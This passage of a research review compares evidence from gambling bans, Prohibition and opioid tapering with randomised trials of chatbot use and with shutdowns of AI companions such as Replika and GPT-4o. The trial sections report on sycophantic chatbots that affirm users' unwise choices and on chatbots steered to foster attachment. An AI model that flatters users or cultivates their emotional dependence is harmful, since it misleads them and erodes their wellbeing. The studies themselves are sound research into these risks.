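The supply of substitutes helps to explain why Norway's ban worked better than Prohibition. Norwegians who used to put spare change into machines at petrol stations would have had to open an account with a foreign website to keep gambling, and many evidently didn't bother. Americans in the 1920s could make alcohol at home from fruit or sugar, and illegally bought alcohol could be much more dangerous than the drinks it replaced. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Norway had a small *s*, the share of users who switched, while Prohibition had a fairly large *s* and a high *m*, the relative harm of the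 substitute. Some OxyContin users similarly turned to heroin after the painkiller's maker redesigned it to be harder to crush.

Enforcement was also easier in Norway. Slot machines are large, stand in public places and have owners the authorities can identify. Prohibition agents had to find thousands of hidden stills and bars, often run with the help of local police. Both Prohibition and American sports betting show that a ban can have an effect without stopping every sale. Making the product inconvenient to get and stopping companies from advertising it may be enough. This works better on people who were only mildly interested than on those who already depend on the product and will go to more trouble to get it. Online age bans may face more difficulty, because a teenager can often reach a banned service and its substitutes from the same phone.

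The case for offering a legal but safer version is plausible but less well tested. Norway introduced its safer gambling machines only after the harm had fallen. During Prohibition, Americans could legally buy "near beer", but it contained almost no alcohol, so it was a poor substitute for people who wanted to get drunk. A safer version has to satisfy existing users enough to keep them from illegal suppliers, without attracting people who would otherwise have abstained. Norway's new machines were fewer than the old ones, players lost money on them more slowly, and only people with a card could use them, so they offered little to attract new players. American betting companies, by contrast, could advertise heavily, and most states set no binding limits on losses.

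Timing may matter as much as design, because a ban or closure affects existing users immediately, while an alternative can take months to arrive. When Red Deer lost its consumption site, extra treatment was already available in the car park. In Toronto, day centres had to handle overdoses among people with nowhere else to go. Neither case is good enough evidence to measure how much advance help reduces the damage. Norwegian gamblers managed without an alternative for a year and a half, but people who depend on opioids have a much harder time doing so.

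## Cohort studies of dependent patients whose supply was cut

Many Americans take prescription opioids every day for years to treat chronic pain. Over the past decade, doctors have reduced or stopped the drugs for large numbers of these patients, sometimes without their agreement. Researchers have used insurance and pharmacy records to track what happened to them. Because everyone in these studies used opioids regularly before the supply was cut, the results are more relevant to people who already rely on a companion chatbot than most evidence about bans is. The studies provide little evidence about people deciding whether to start taking opioids, who may benefit most from stricter prescribing.

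### From voluntary advice to forced cut-offs

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to consider reducing a patient's opioids if the risks outweighed the benefits. The advice was voluntary, but some states and health systems turned it into dose limits with few exceptions.

In *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain*, Dowell, Ragan and colleagues (2022) say that rapid tapers, abrupt stops and clinics' dismissals of patients were misapplications of the CDC's 2016 guideline, and that they contributed to untreated pain, serious withdrawal symptoms, overdoses and suicidal behaviour. The CDC had an interest in blaming the misuse of its guideline rather than the guideline itself, but it still changed its approach. The new version gives separate advice for patients who might start opioids and those already taking them.

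### Overdoses and mental health crises after a taper

In this research, "taper" usually means any sustained dose reduction above a certain size, even if the patient never stops completely. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli et al., 2021) set the threshold at 15% and covered 113,618 patients who had been on stable, fairly high doses. Overdoses were 68% more frequent after a taper than without one. Mental health crises occurred at a rate of 7.6 per 100 patients per year after a taper, compared with 3.3 without one.

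In *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022) studied whether the danger persisted in 19,377 of the tapered patients. They compared each patient's second year after the taper with the period before it. Emergency visits and admissions for overdose or withdrawal rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients a year, a 57% increase after adjustment, although the researchers had expected lower doses to reduce harm by then. Mental health crises, meaning emergency or hospital treatment for depression, anxiety or self-harm, rose by 52%.

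Comparing patients with themselves over time removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as sex or family history. The results can still reflect other changes during that time, such as a decline in a patient's health or the arrival of fentanyl in the local drug market.

The overdose pattern also complicates the case against tapering. By the second year, only 15% of tapers had led to patients stopping completely, and in a quarter of tapers the dose was back near its original level. Overdoses nearly doubled among patients whose dose had returned to that level, but did not rise significantly among those who had stopped. Repeated changes in dose may be dangerous in themselves, or doctors may have raised the dose again for the patients who were coping worst.

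Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, excluded patients with signs of addiction or misuse, since doctors might have cut their doses for that reason. Across 415,123 treatment episodes, 0.96% of patients on a steady dose had an overdose or a suicidal crisis in the months that followed, compared with 1.10% of those whose dose was tapered, a difference of about 15 cases per 10,000 patients.

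Among patients who stopped abruptly, the figure was 1.28%, not significantly different from that for a steady dose. But abrupt stops made up less than 2% of the episodes, so the estimate is imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a 3% reduction in risk to a 79% increase, so they don't show that stopping abruptly is safe.

Both studies found the clearest harm among patients on the highest doses. In Fenton and colleagues' study, mental health crises rose two and a half times among patients who had been taking the equivalent of at least 300 mg of morphine a day. Larochelle and colleagues found no increase after tapering among patients on less than 90 mg. One would expect this pattern if losing the drug caused the harm, although patients on very high doses also tend to be more seriously ill.

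### Interrupted prescriptions in British Columbia

In *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues (2022) followed 14,037 people in British Columbia for a median of 3.7 years. Stopping opioids was associated with a 44% higher risk of overdose among people without a diagnosed opioid addiction, and with more than triple the risk among people with an addiction who were not taking methadone or a similar medicine.

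Kennedy and colleagues suggest that some patients turned to illegal opioids to relieve pain or withdrawal symptoms. More than 73% of the province's overdose deaths at the time involved illegally made fentanyl. Patients who had gone without opioids would also have lost some of their tolerance, so a dose they had once managed could kill them. This loss of physical tolerance has no obvious counterpart among chatbot users.

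The study counted any gap of seven days or more between prescriptions as a stop, and 91% of the patients had at least one. Many of these gaps were probably late refills rather than a doctor's decision to stop prescribing, so the result is better evidence about interrupted supply than about deliberate cut-offs.

Tapering had no significant effect on overdoses among people without an addiction, but it was associated with a 69% lower risk among those with an untreated addiction. This is very different from Agnoli and colleagues' result, perhaps because most of the Canadian patients took lower doses and the study counted smaller dose reductions. A successful taper may also be a sign that a patient was already recovering.

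### Patients who were already in trouble

Doctors often reduce a patient's opioid dose because they see warning signs, such as heavy sedation or misuse of the pills. Medical records often omit these signs, so researchers may blame the reduction for harm that would have happened anyway.

This concern led a US National Academies committee not to carry out a tapering study that an earlier committee had designed. Its report, *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025), reviews 31 tapering studies and concludes that research of this type is severely limited as evidence on whether tapering causes deaths.

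It also described a timing problem. A taper appears in pharmacy records only after a patient has collected several smaller prescriptions, so a patient who dies in the first weeks is not recorded as tapering. If researchers count those weeks as part of the taper, tapering looks safer than it is, because everyone in the taper group survived them by definition. Larochelle and colleagues avoided this by counting each patient under every treatment that fitted the records so far. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that this problem may have affected their results.

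In *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality* (2025), Yang, Prajapati and colleagues studied Americans aged 65 and over. Patients on a rapid taper had 26% lower odds of an overdose than those on a steady dose, but 28% higher odds of dying. Patients whose dose had increased also had higher odds of dying. Yang and colleagues conclude that any change of dose may be harmful. A hidden decline in health may also have led to both the change of dose and the death.

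### When the doctor leaves

Researchers can get around this problem by studying patients who lost their supply for reasons unrelated to them. In January 2026, Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Just hell patients stranded without pain medications at Oregon Medical Group* described such a case. Jeff Canter, a physician assistant, left the clinic in July 2025. He estimated that several hundred patients then struggled to get pain medication and other treatment, and some called him in tears.

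In a 2024 BMJ paper, Sabety, Neprash and colleagues studied the same kind of loss nationally. They compared two groups of 48,079 patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The prescribers of one group had retired, died or stopped seeing patients, while those of the other had stayed. Doctors rarely retire because one patient is misusing pills, so the two groups should have been similar.

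Patients on long-term opioids had more mental health crises and hospital visits after their prescriber left, but these subsided after several months. Overdoses and deaths did not change significantly. In Stanford Health Policy's *What Happens When Patients Lose Their Long-Term Opioid Treatment?*, Sabety calls the loss of long-term opioids "far less harmful than previously thought".

That may be too reassuring. Some patients whose doctor leaves find another who will prescribe the same drug, and including them makes the effect on those who don't look smaller. Older patients may also be less likely than younger ones to buy fentanyl. Still, this study has the strongest design of the pain studies, and its results suggest that patients' existing problems caused part of the increase in overdoses that other studies found. The increase in mental health crises is harder to attribute to those problems,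 because it also appeared when patients were cut off for reasons unrelated to their condition.

Suicide remains poorly understood. *Protocol for research examination of individual suicides occurring in chronic pain* sets out a plan to interview relatives of people who killed themselves after their opioids were reduced or stopped. Nobody had done such interviews before, and they might show whether the loss of the drug, the pain or something else in the person's life came first.

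### Slow and fast tapers

These studies give reason to avoid forced cut-offs. Some of their results suggest that a slow taper is safer than a fast one, but they do not prove it. Agnoli and colleagues found that each additional 10 percentage points of monthly dose reduction was associated with 9% more overdoses and 18% more mental health crises. *Association of Opioid Dose Reduction With Opioid Overdose and Opioid Use Disorder* (DiPrete et al., 2022), a North Carolina study, found that over the longer term, overdoses were most common after rapid reductions. Patients on gradual tapers did best for the first six to nine months, but after that, those whose doses had not been reduced did better.

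Krebs, Clothier and colleagues (2025), in *Report of Preliminary Results*, studied 207,204 military veterans. Deaths did not increase after the veterans' opioid supply was cut by less than half, but were 23% higher after larger cuts. This increase occurred only among veterans whose supply fell to zero at some point, and more than half of them later collected opioids again. Someone admitted to hospital with a fatal illness might stop collecting pills from an outpatient pharmacy, which would make stopping opioids look deadlier than it is. Krebs and colleagues found no difference in suicides, but only 208 veterans in the study killed themselves.

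The table gives each group's risk relative to patients on a steady dose, where 1 means no difference.

| Study | Outcome | Smaller or slower reduction | Larger, faster or complete reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larochelle and colleagues | Overdose or suicidal crisis | 1.15 | 1.34 (not significant) |
| Kennedy and colleagues, patients without addiction | Overdose | 1.14 (not significant) | 1.44 |
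| Krebs and colleagues | Death | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.23 |
| Yang and colleagues | Overdose | 0.97 (not significant) | 0.74 |
| Yang and colleagues | Death | 1.09 (not significant) | 1.28 |

Most of the figures are higher in the right-hand column, but the patients in the two columns differed. A doctor may stop the pills at once if they suspect a patient is selling them, but taper them gently over a year if the patient is doing well. Definitions of a slow taper also vary. Yang and colleagues counted reductions of up to 40% a month as slow, whereas the CDC's example is about 10% a month. Prescription records also don't show whether the patient agreed to the change, which could matter more than its speed.

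Dowell and colleagues cite research on both the benefits and the risks of tapering. Randomised trials could resolve some of the conflict between these findings. By June 2024, the National Academies committee had identified 14 trials under way, three of which directly compared different ways of tapering. Most of the 14 were too small to detect a difference in deaths, and patients who agree to join such a trial may be unusually willing to cut down.

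How long someone has been taking a high dose may also affect the risk. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025) studied 12,866 Californians who had recently reached six months on high doses. Those who began tapering within the next three months had about half the overdose risk of those who did not. The result is tentative because only 75 people overdosed and the patients' health system, Kaiser Permanente, ran an extensive programme to support safer prescribing. But it suggests that reducing use early, and with help, may be safer than doing so after years of dependence.

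### Leaving methadone or buprenorphine treatment

Cohort studies are large enough to compare death rates, unlike the randomised trials of maintenance treatment. *Mortality during and after specialist alcohol and other drug treatment* reports 0.84 deaths a year per 100 people in New South Wales, Australia, during treatment with methadone or a similar medicine, and 1.21 afterwards. *Suboxone*, a review of buprenorphine treatment, cites a larger analysis in which the death rate during treatment was less than half the rate outside it.

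The danger is greatest just after patients leave treatment. According to *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment*, overdoses were about 13 times as frequent in the first four weeks after leaving as among patients settled in treatment, but only about a third more frequent after that. In *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors*, of the 5,182 people who stopped treatment, about 1% overdosed and 14 died between the second and fifth days after their last dose.

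Patients often leave treatment because they have gone back to heroin, so relapse could explain both the departure and the overdose. Losing health insurance can end treatment without a relapse. HMP Global Learning Network's *Health Plan Disenrollment After MOUD Initiation Tied to Higher Mortality* describes 20,011 Americans who had started buprenorphine or naltrexone. More than a third left their insurance plan within two years, and leaving was associated with a 51% higher risk of death. Some had probably also lost a job, which can itself be dangerous. But the sharp peak in overdoses in the first month is hard to attribute to poverty or poor health, which usually last much longer.

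### OxyContin and the move to heroin

In August 2010 Purdue Pharma made its painkiller OxyContin safer by replacing it with a version that was much harder to crush. Patients who swallowed the pills whole could carry on as before, but the change cut off the usual supply of people who crushed them to snort or inject the drug.

The economists Abby Alpert, David Powell and Rosalie Pacula, in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), compared states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. After OxyContin was reformulated, misuse fell most in the states where it had been common, but heroin deaths then rose fastest there. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power, in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2019), found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the reformulation. They estimated that a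 heroin death replaced each prescription opioid death that was prevented.

Both studies are natural experiments that compare places, so they do not follow individual users from one drug to the other. Heroin was becoming easier to buy in parts of the country, but that could explain the results only if its supply grew most in the places where OxyContin misuse had been common, and did so just when the new pill came out. The new pill may also have kept some people from starting to inject or snort opioids, a benefit that would take years to show up in death rates.

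## Randomised trials with AI users

Most people in randomised trials of AI did not depend on a chatbot. One trial took AI assistants away from regular users. The others gave people a chatbot to talk to for between 15 minutes and eight weeks.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses. The researchers gave the comparison group a one-day break rather than none so that its members would be less likely to drop out or give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

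Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile. Two weeks after people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. During the break, the 14-day group also had more in-person contact and felt better supported. Mood, general well-being and time spent working did not change measurably.

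Some participants said they asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI, such as a recipe. Only about 8% of the written answers mentioned this, and 42% described little or no change in the participant's social life.

This result favours abstinence, but the effect was small, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect one three times as large. Participants knew which group they were in. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, although adjusting for this gave similar estimates. Participants earned $80 for completing the 14-day break and $5.71 for completing the one-day break. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, helped to fund the payments, but the finding is unfavourable to its product.

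It is also unclear why the difference in loneliness lasted. At the follow-up, the 14-day group said they were still using AI less, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference in use.

The trial provides little evidence about people who rely on AI emotionally. About 84% of participants said they used AI most often for productivity, and a fifth had never used it socially. Only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Everyone had also agreed in advance to stop using AI in return for $40 a week. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every night might have refused that offer and never entered the trial. Participants also knew when they would get their access back, unlike people who lose access because a company closes its service.

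Loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but daily time spent on it made no difference. Long use is a poor sign of emotional reliance, since a programmer may have used ChatGPT for years to write code. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that *w*, which stood for what users lose when they stop in the earlier worked example, is small for people who use AI mainly for work, at least for loneliness and mood, but it remains unknown for reliant users.

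### Relief after a single conversation

Talking to a chatbot can make people feel less lonely for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by about seven points after talking to the chatbot or the stranger. It did not change significantly after watching YouTube, and it rose by five points among people who did nothing. Each group had fewer than 60 people, too few to establish that a chatbot works as well as a person.

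A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested whether a chatbot's manner affected loneliness. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a conversation with a caring chatbot and by 2.1 points after one with an assistant that gave no emotional responses. It did not fall among people who used a chatbot limited to tasks such as arithmetic and grammar. Feeling heard seemed to account for much of the difference.

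In a week-long trial, 314 people talked to the caring chatbot for 15 minutes a day and felt about six points less lonely after each session. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that AI companions reduce loneliness over a week as well as a day. But loneliness also fell among 362 people who only answered a daily questionnaire. The chatbot users' loneliness averaged 36.6 points before their conversations, while the questionnaire group's averaged 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth. The relief from each session therefore seems to have worn off by the next day.

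### Several weeks with a chatbot

In longer trials, chatbots have had little average effect on loneliness. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. None of the nine combinations had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

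People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this does not show that heavy use caused the harm. They took account of how lonely people were at the start, but a break-up during the month, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT.

An earlier version of the paper reported that people using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment weakens the comparison because the type of chatbot affected how long people talked, averaging 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing only people who talked for the same length of time can undo the balance that random assignment created.

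Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, as did contact with other people. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes. Most participants used it lightly, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI.

Two smaller trials did include people who were not given a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of belonging and satisfaction with one's relationships. Only 155 people finished, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

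People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones, but did not score differently on social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are habit-forming for everyone who tries them, but it is less informative about people who seek one out because they are lonely.

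UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that in the other trial, 296 first-year university students spent two weeks either texting another student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam improved students' mood afterwards but reduced loneliness no more than the journal did.

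Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, warned that students have many chances to meet people and that a chatbot might be more valuable to someone isolated, such as an elderly person. The trial supports offering chatbot users human company, but it does not show that they would find it on their own if they lost the chatbot.

### Making a chatbot less friendly or less flattering

Two larger trials changed how a chatbot behaved, which makes them more relevant to harm reduction than to abstinence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a language model to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences, while the colder ones were formal. In the main trial, 2,028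 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale at the first session, but four points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet users of the friendlier versions felt about six points sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. They did not find the chatbot more helpful, and after a month their emotional and social health was no better.

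Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less but miss it more, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. About 23% of participants fitted this pattern. They estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more would develop the pattern. The measure combines ratings of the chatbot with reports of sadness when conversations ended, so it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

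Attachment was strongest with a moderately friendly version, and the typical model released in 2025 was not much less friendly. The results therefore give designers a reason to make chatbots encourage relationships less, since this reduced attachment without measured harm to users' health. However, making chatbots too cold may also be harmful. Among people who said goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the trial, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% for any other version.

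Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Overall, 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Of these trials, this one came closest to studying a cut-off from an AI companion, but participants had used theirs for only a month and had expected the trial to end.

The trial also assigned conversation topics at random. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they did no worse than a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Talking about emotions may therefore have been harmless in itself but less useful than talking about something else. The comparison with the separate group is less reliable because the researchers had not randomly divided people between the two studies.

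Flattery is another trait designers can change, and it matters partly because people act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot (one that affirms whatever the user thinks), a neutral one, a challenging one, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. They were also nearly as willing to ask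 the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

The researchers chose topics in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, so flattery could do more harm than in most conversations. The main comparison was between two chatbots, so it does not show whether a neutral chatbot is better than no chatbot.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without being told which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough. Similarly, in the gambling trials, prompting customers to set deposit limits they could later remove did not reduce their losses.

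### A chatbot built for therapy

The clearest benefits came from Therabot, a chatbot that Dartmouth College researchers designed to treat mental illness. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for eight weeks, sending daily reminders during the first four, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group.

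Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. These figures compare users of the chatbot, Therabot, with their own earlier scores. Some users would have improved without it, so the percentages overstate its effect.

A waiting list is also a weak comparison, because people on it receive no attention and know they are missing out. The trial cannot show whether Therabot's training in therapy mattered or whether any attentive chatbot would have helped. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials that compare such chatbots with another treatment. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a better design, comparing a therapy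 chatbot with ChatGPT and with a group that only completed assessments. But their pilot had 185 people, too few to detect a modest difference between the two chatbots.

Staff monitored Therabot's conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses. The results therefore apply to a supervised service, whereas an ordinary companion app may have nobody watching. Heinz and colleagues wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025).

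Therabot's users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, said users seemed to be forming relationships with it. Even a chatbot that treats an illness successfully may therefore make users emotionally reliant on it, which could make losing access to it harder.

### Why the results can all be true

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Main result |
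|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT users, mostly for productivity | One day without AI | 2 weeks | Less loneliness without AI |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Adults recruited online | Daily questionnaire | 1 week | Less loneliness just after each chat |
| Fang and colleagues | Adults, most new to companion chatbots | Other ways of using ChatGPT | 4 weeks | No significant effect of mode or topic |
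| Guingrich and Graziano | Adults recruited online | Word games | 3 weeks | No significant effect on loneliness |
| UBC | First-year students | Texting a student, or a journal | 2 weeks | Less loneliness only after texting a student |
| Kirk and colleagues | British adults | Colder versions of the chatbot | 4 weeks | More attachment, no better health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | American adults | Neutral chatbot | 3 weeks | Less satisfaction with social life |
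| Heinz and colleagues | Adults with mental health problems | Waiting list | 8 weeks | Fewer symptoms |

These results need not conflict, because the studies measured effects over different periods. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, while most of the others looked for changes over weeks. Someone can feel better after each conversation and still be just as lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern within one trial, where the friendlier versions improved people's mood after conversations but not their health after a month.

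Results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A chatbot may be better than sitting alone for 15 minutes and worse than texting another student. Trials that take AI away also test something different from trials that add it. Replika took up as little as ten minutes a day, and participants in that trial could keep using other AI tools. Zhao and colleagues took every major assistant away from daily ChatGPT users, including for tasks that might otherwise have led them to ask someone for help.

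The participants and products also differed. Therabot's users had symptoms that treatment could reduce, while many people in the other trials had no particular problem for a chatbot to solve. A supporter of bans who cited the abstinence trial, or an opponent who cited Therabot, would be applying the results to people and products that the researchers had not studied. None of the trials focused on children, whom many of the proposed bans would cover.

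Several of the trials also used GPT-4o or older models, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that their model was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Newer models may comfort people more effectively, be harder to give up, or both.

### The missing trial

No trial has compared the main options for people who already rely on a companion chatbot. Such a trial would recruit adults who regularly use one for comfort and randomly assign them to continue with a version designed to be safer, lose access gradually, or lose access immediately. A fourth group that kept the existing product would show whether the redesigned version was safer.

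Researchers would need to measure distress, suicidal thoughts, loneliness and contact with other people, starting in the first few days. In the opioid studies, some harms peaked within a month and others lasted into a second year. A short trial could therefore miss harm that develops slowly, and a single survey at the end could miss an early crisis.

The researchers would also have to record whether people moved to another chatbot. Zhao and colleagues could detect ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but their extension blocked other assistants only in the browser. That may be adequate for people who use AI to write emails, but someone who has just lost access to an AI companion has a much stronger reason to look for a substitute on their phone.

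The trial would have to be far larger than the Swedish buprenorphine trial, because the effects would probably be smaller. By a standard calculation, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group, and detecting 0.1 takes about 1,600. If 2% of one group and 3% of another had a suicidal crisis, the trial would need about 3,800 people per group to detect the difference reliably. Companies could find that many reliant users more easily than universities could. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 4% of British adults used AI daily for company or emotional support.

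Ethics is a harder problem, because researchers could not responsibly cut off someone in crisis for an experiment. People who volunteered for a trial that might take away their AI companion would also tend to be the least attached to it. A company that had already decided to close a service could partly avoid both problems by randomly choosing which users lost access at once and which lost it gradually. Everyone would lose the service anyway, so the trial would add little risk if all users received support. To test continued use, the company would have to keep a safer version running for some of them.

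Evidence about what happens when people lose an AI companion comes mainly from sources weaker than randomised trials. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), for example, analyses posts from five Reddit communities for AI companion users. Such posts cannot show whether withdrawing access gradually would have helped.

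## What happened when AI companions were banned, changed or shut down

Companies have repeatedly taken AI companions away from people who were using them, creating natural experiments that researchers could not ethically have run. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 such events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety concerns, legal pressure or another organisation's rules led to 15 of them, and money or company strategy led to 11. The company did not adequately explain the change beforehand in 20 cases, and offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations, in 22.

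The best-known events differed in what people lost and how much warning they had.

| Event | What users lost | Who lost it | Notice | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play | All users | None | Restored to existing users in March 2023 |
| Soulmate, September 2023 | The whole service | All users | About a week | Permanent closure |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | One model within ChatGPT | Most users | None | Restored to paying users within days |
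| Character.AI, November 2025 | Open-ended chat | Under-18s | About four weeks, with a daily cap | Permanent ban |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The same model | Paying users who still chose it | About two weeks | Permanent retirement |

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika gave each user a single companion that could act as a friend, partner or spouse. About half of its users were in a romantic relationship with theirs, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not properly check ages. Within days, users around the world found that their companions were still available but rejected sexual advances they had previously accepted.

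De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues treated this change and the later launch of GPT-5 as natural experiments in *Mourning the loss of AI companions* (2026). They analysed 54,861 online posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 people, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026). After each change, posts became more negative, and more of them described a loss or asked for the old version back.

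*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports a stronger reaction among Replika users, who expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health and more often wrote that their companion's personality had gone completely. On both platforms, people who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to write in these ways.

The researchers also tested whether users were grieving or merely annoyed. They asked Replika users how they would feel about losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car. Users expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things, but to mourn it more than anything except the pet. These were predictions, and people often overestimate how long a loss will upset them. Still, if users saw Replika as just another product, it is hard to explain why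 they expected to mourn it more without being more disappointed.

In late March 2023, after about seven weeks of protest, the company restored erotic role-play to people who had joined before February, but not to newer users. This meant different rules for people who already relied on the feature and people who might start using it. The reversal also ended the natural experiment, so nobody could measure how a permanent loss would have affected the users who got it back.

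### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Wu (2026) notes in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI presented lower levels of "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements, so the switch was a rare real-world test of replacing a product with one its maker considered safer. Users could keep talking to ChatGPT in the same app at the same price.

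Many users objected immediately. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

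Lai also found that posts that mentioned losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make demands about users' rights (28% against 15%), but were not significantly more likely to express grief. The sample came from only 381 accounts, all of which had joined a campaign, so it doesn't show how many of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users felt the same way.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying users within days. From late September, though, ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February. It said at the time that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure understates demand, because people with free accounts could no longer choose the model.

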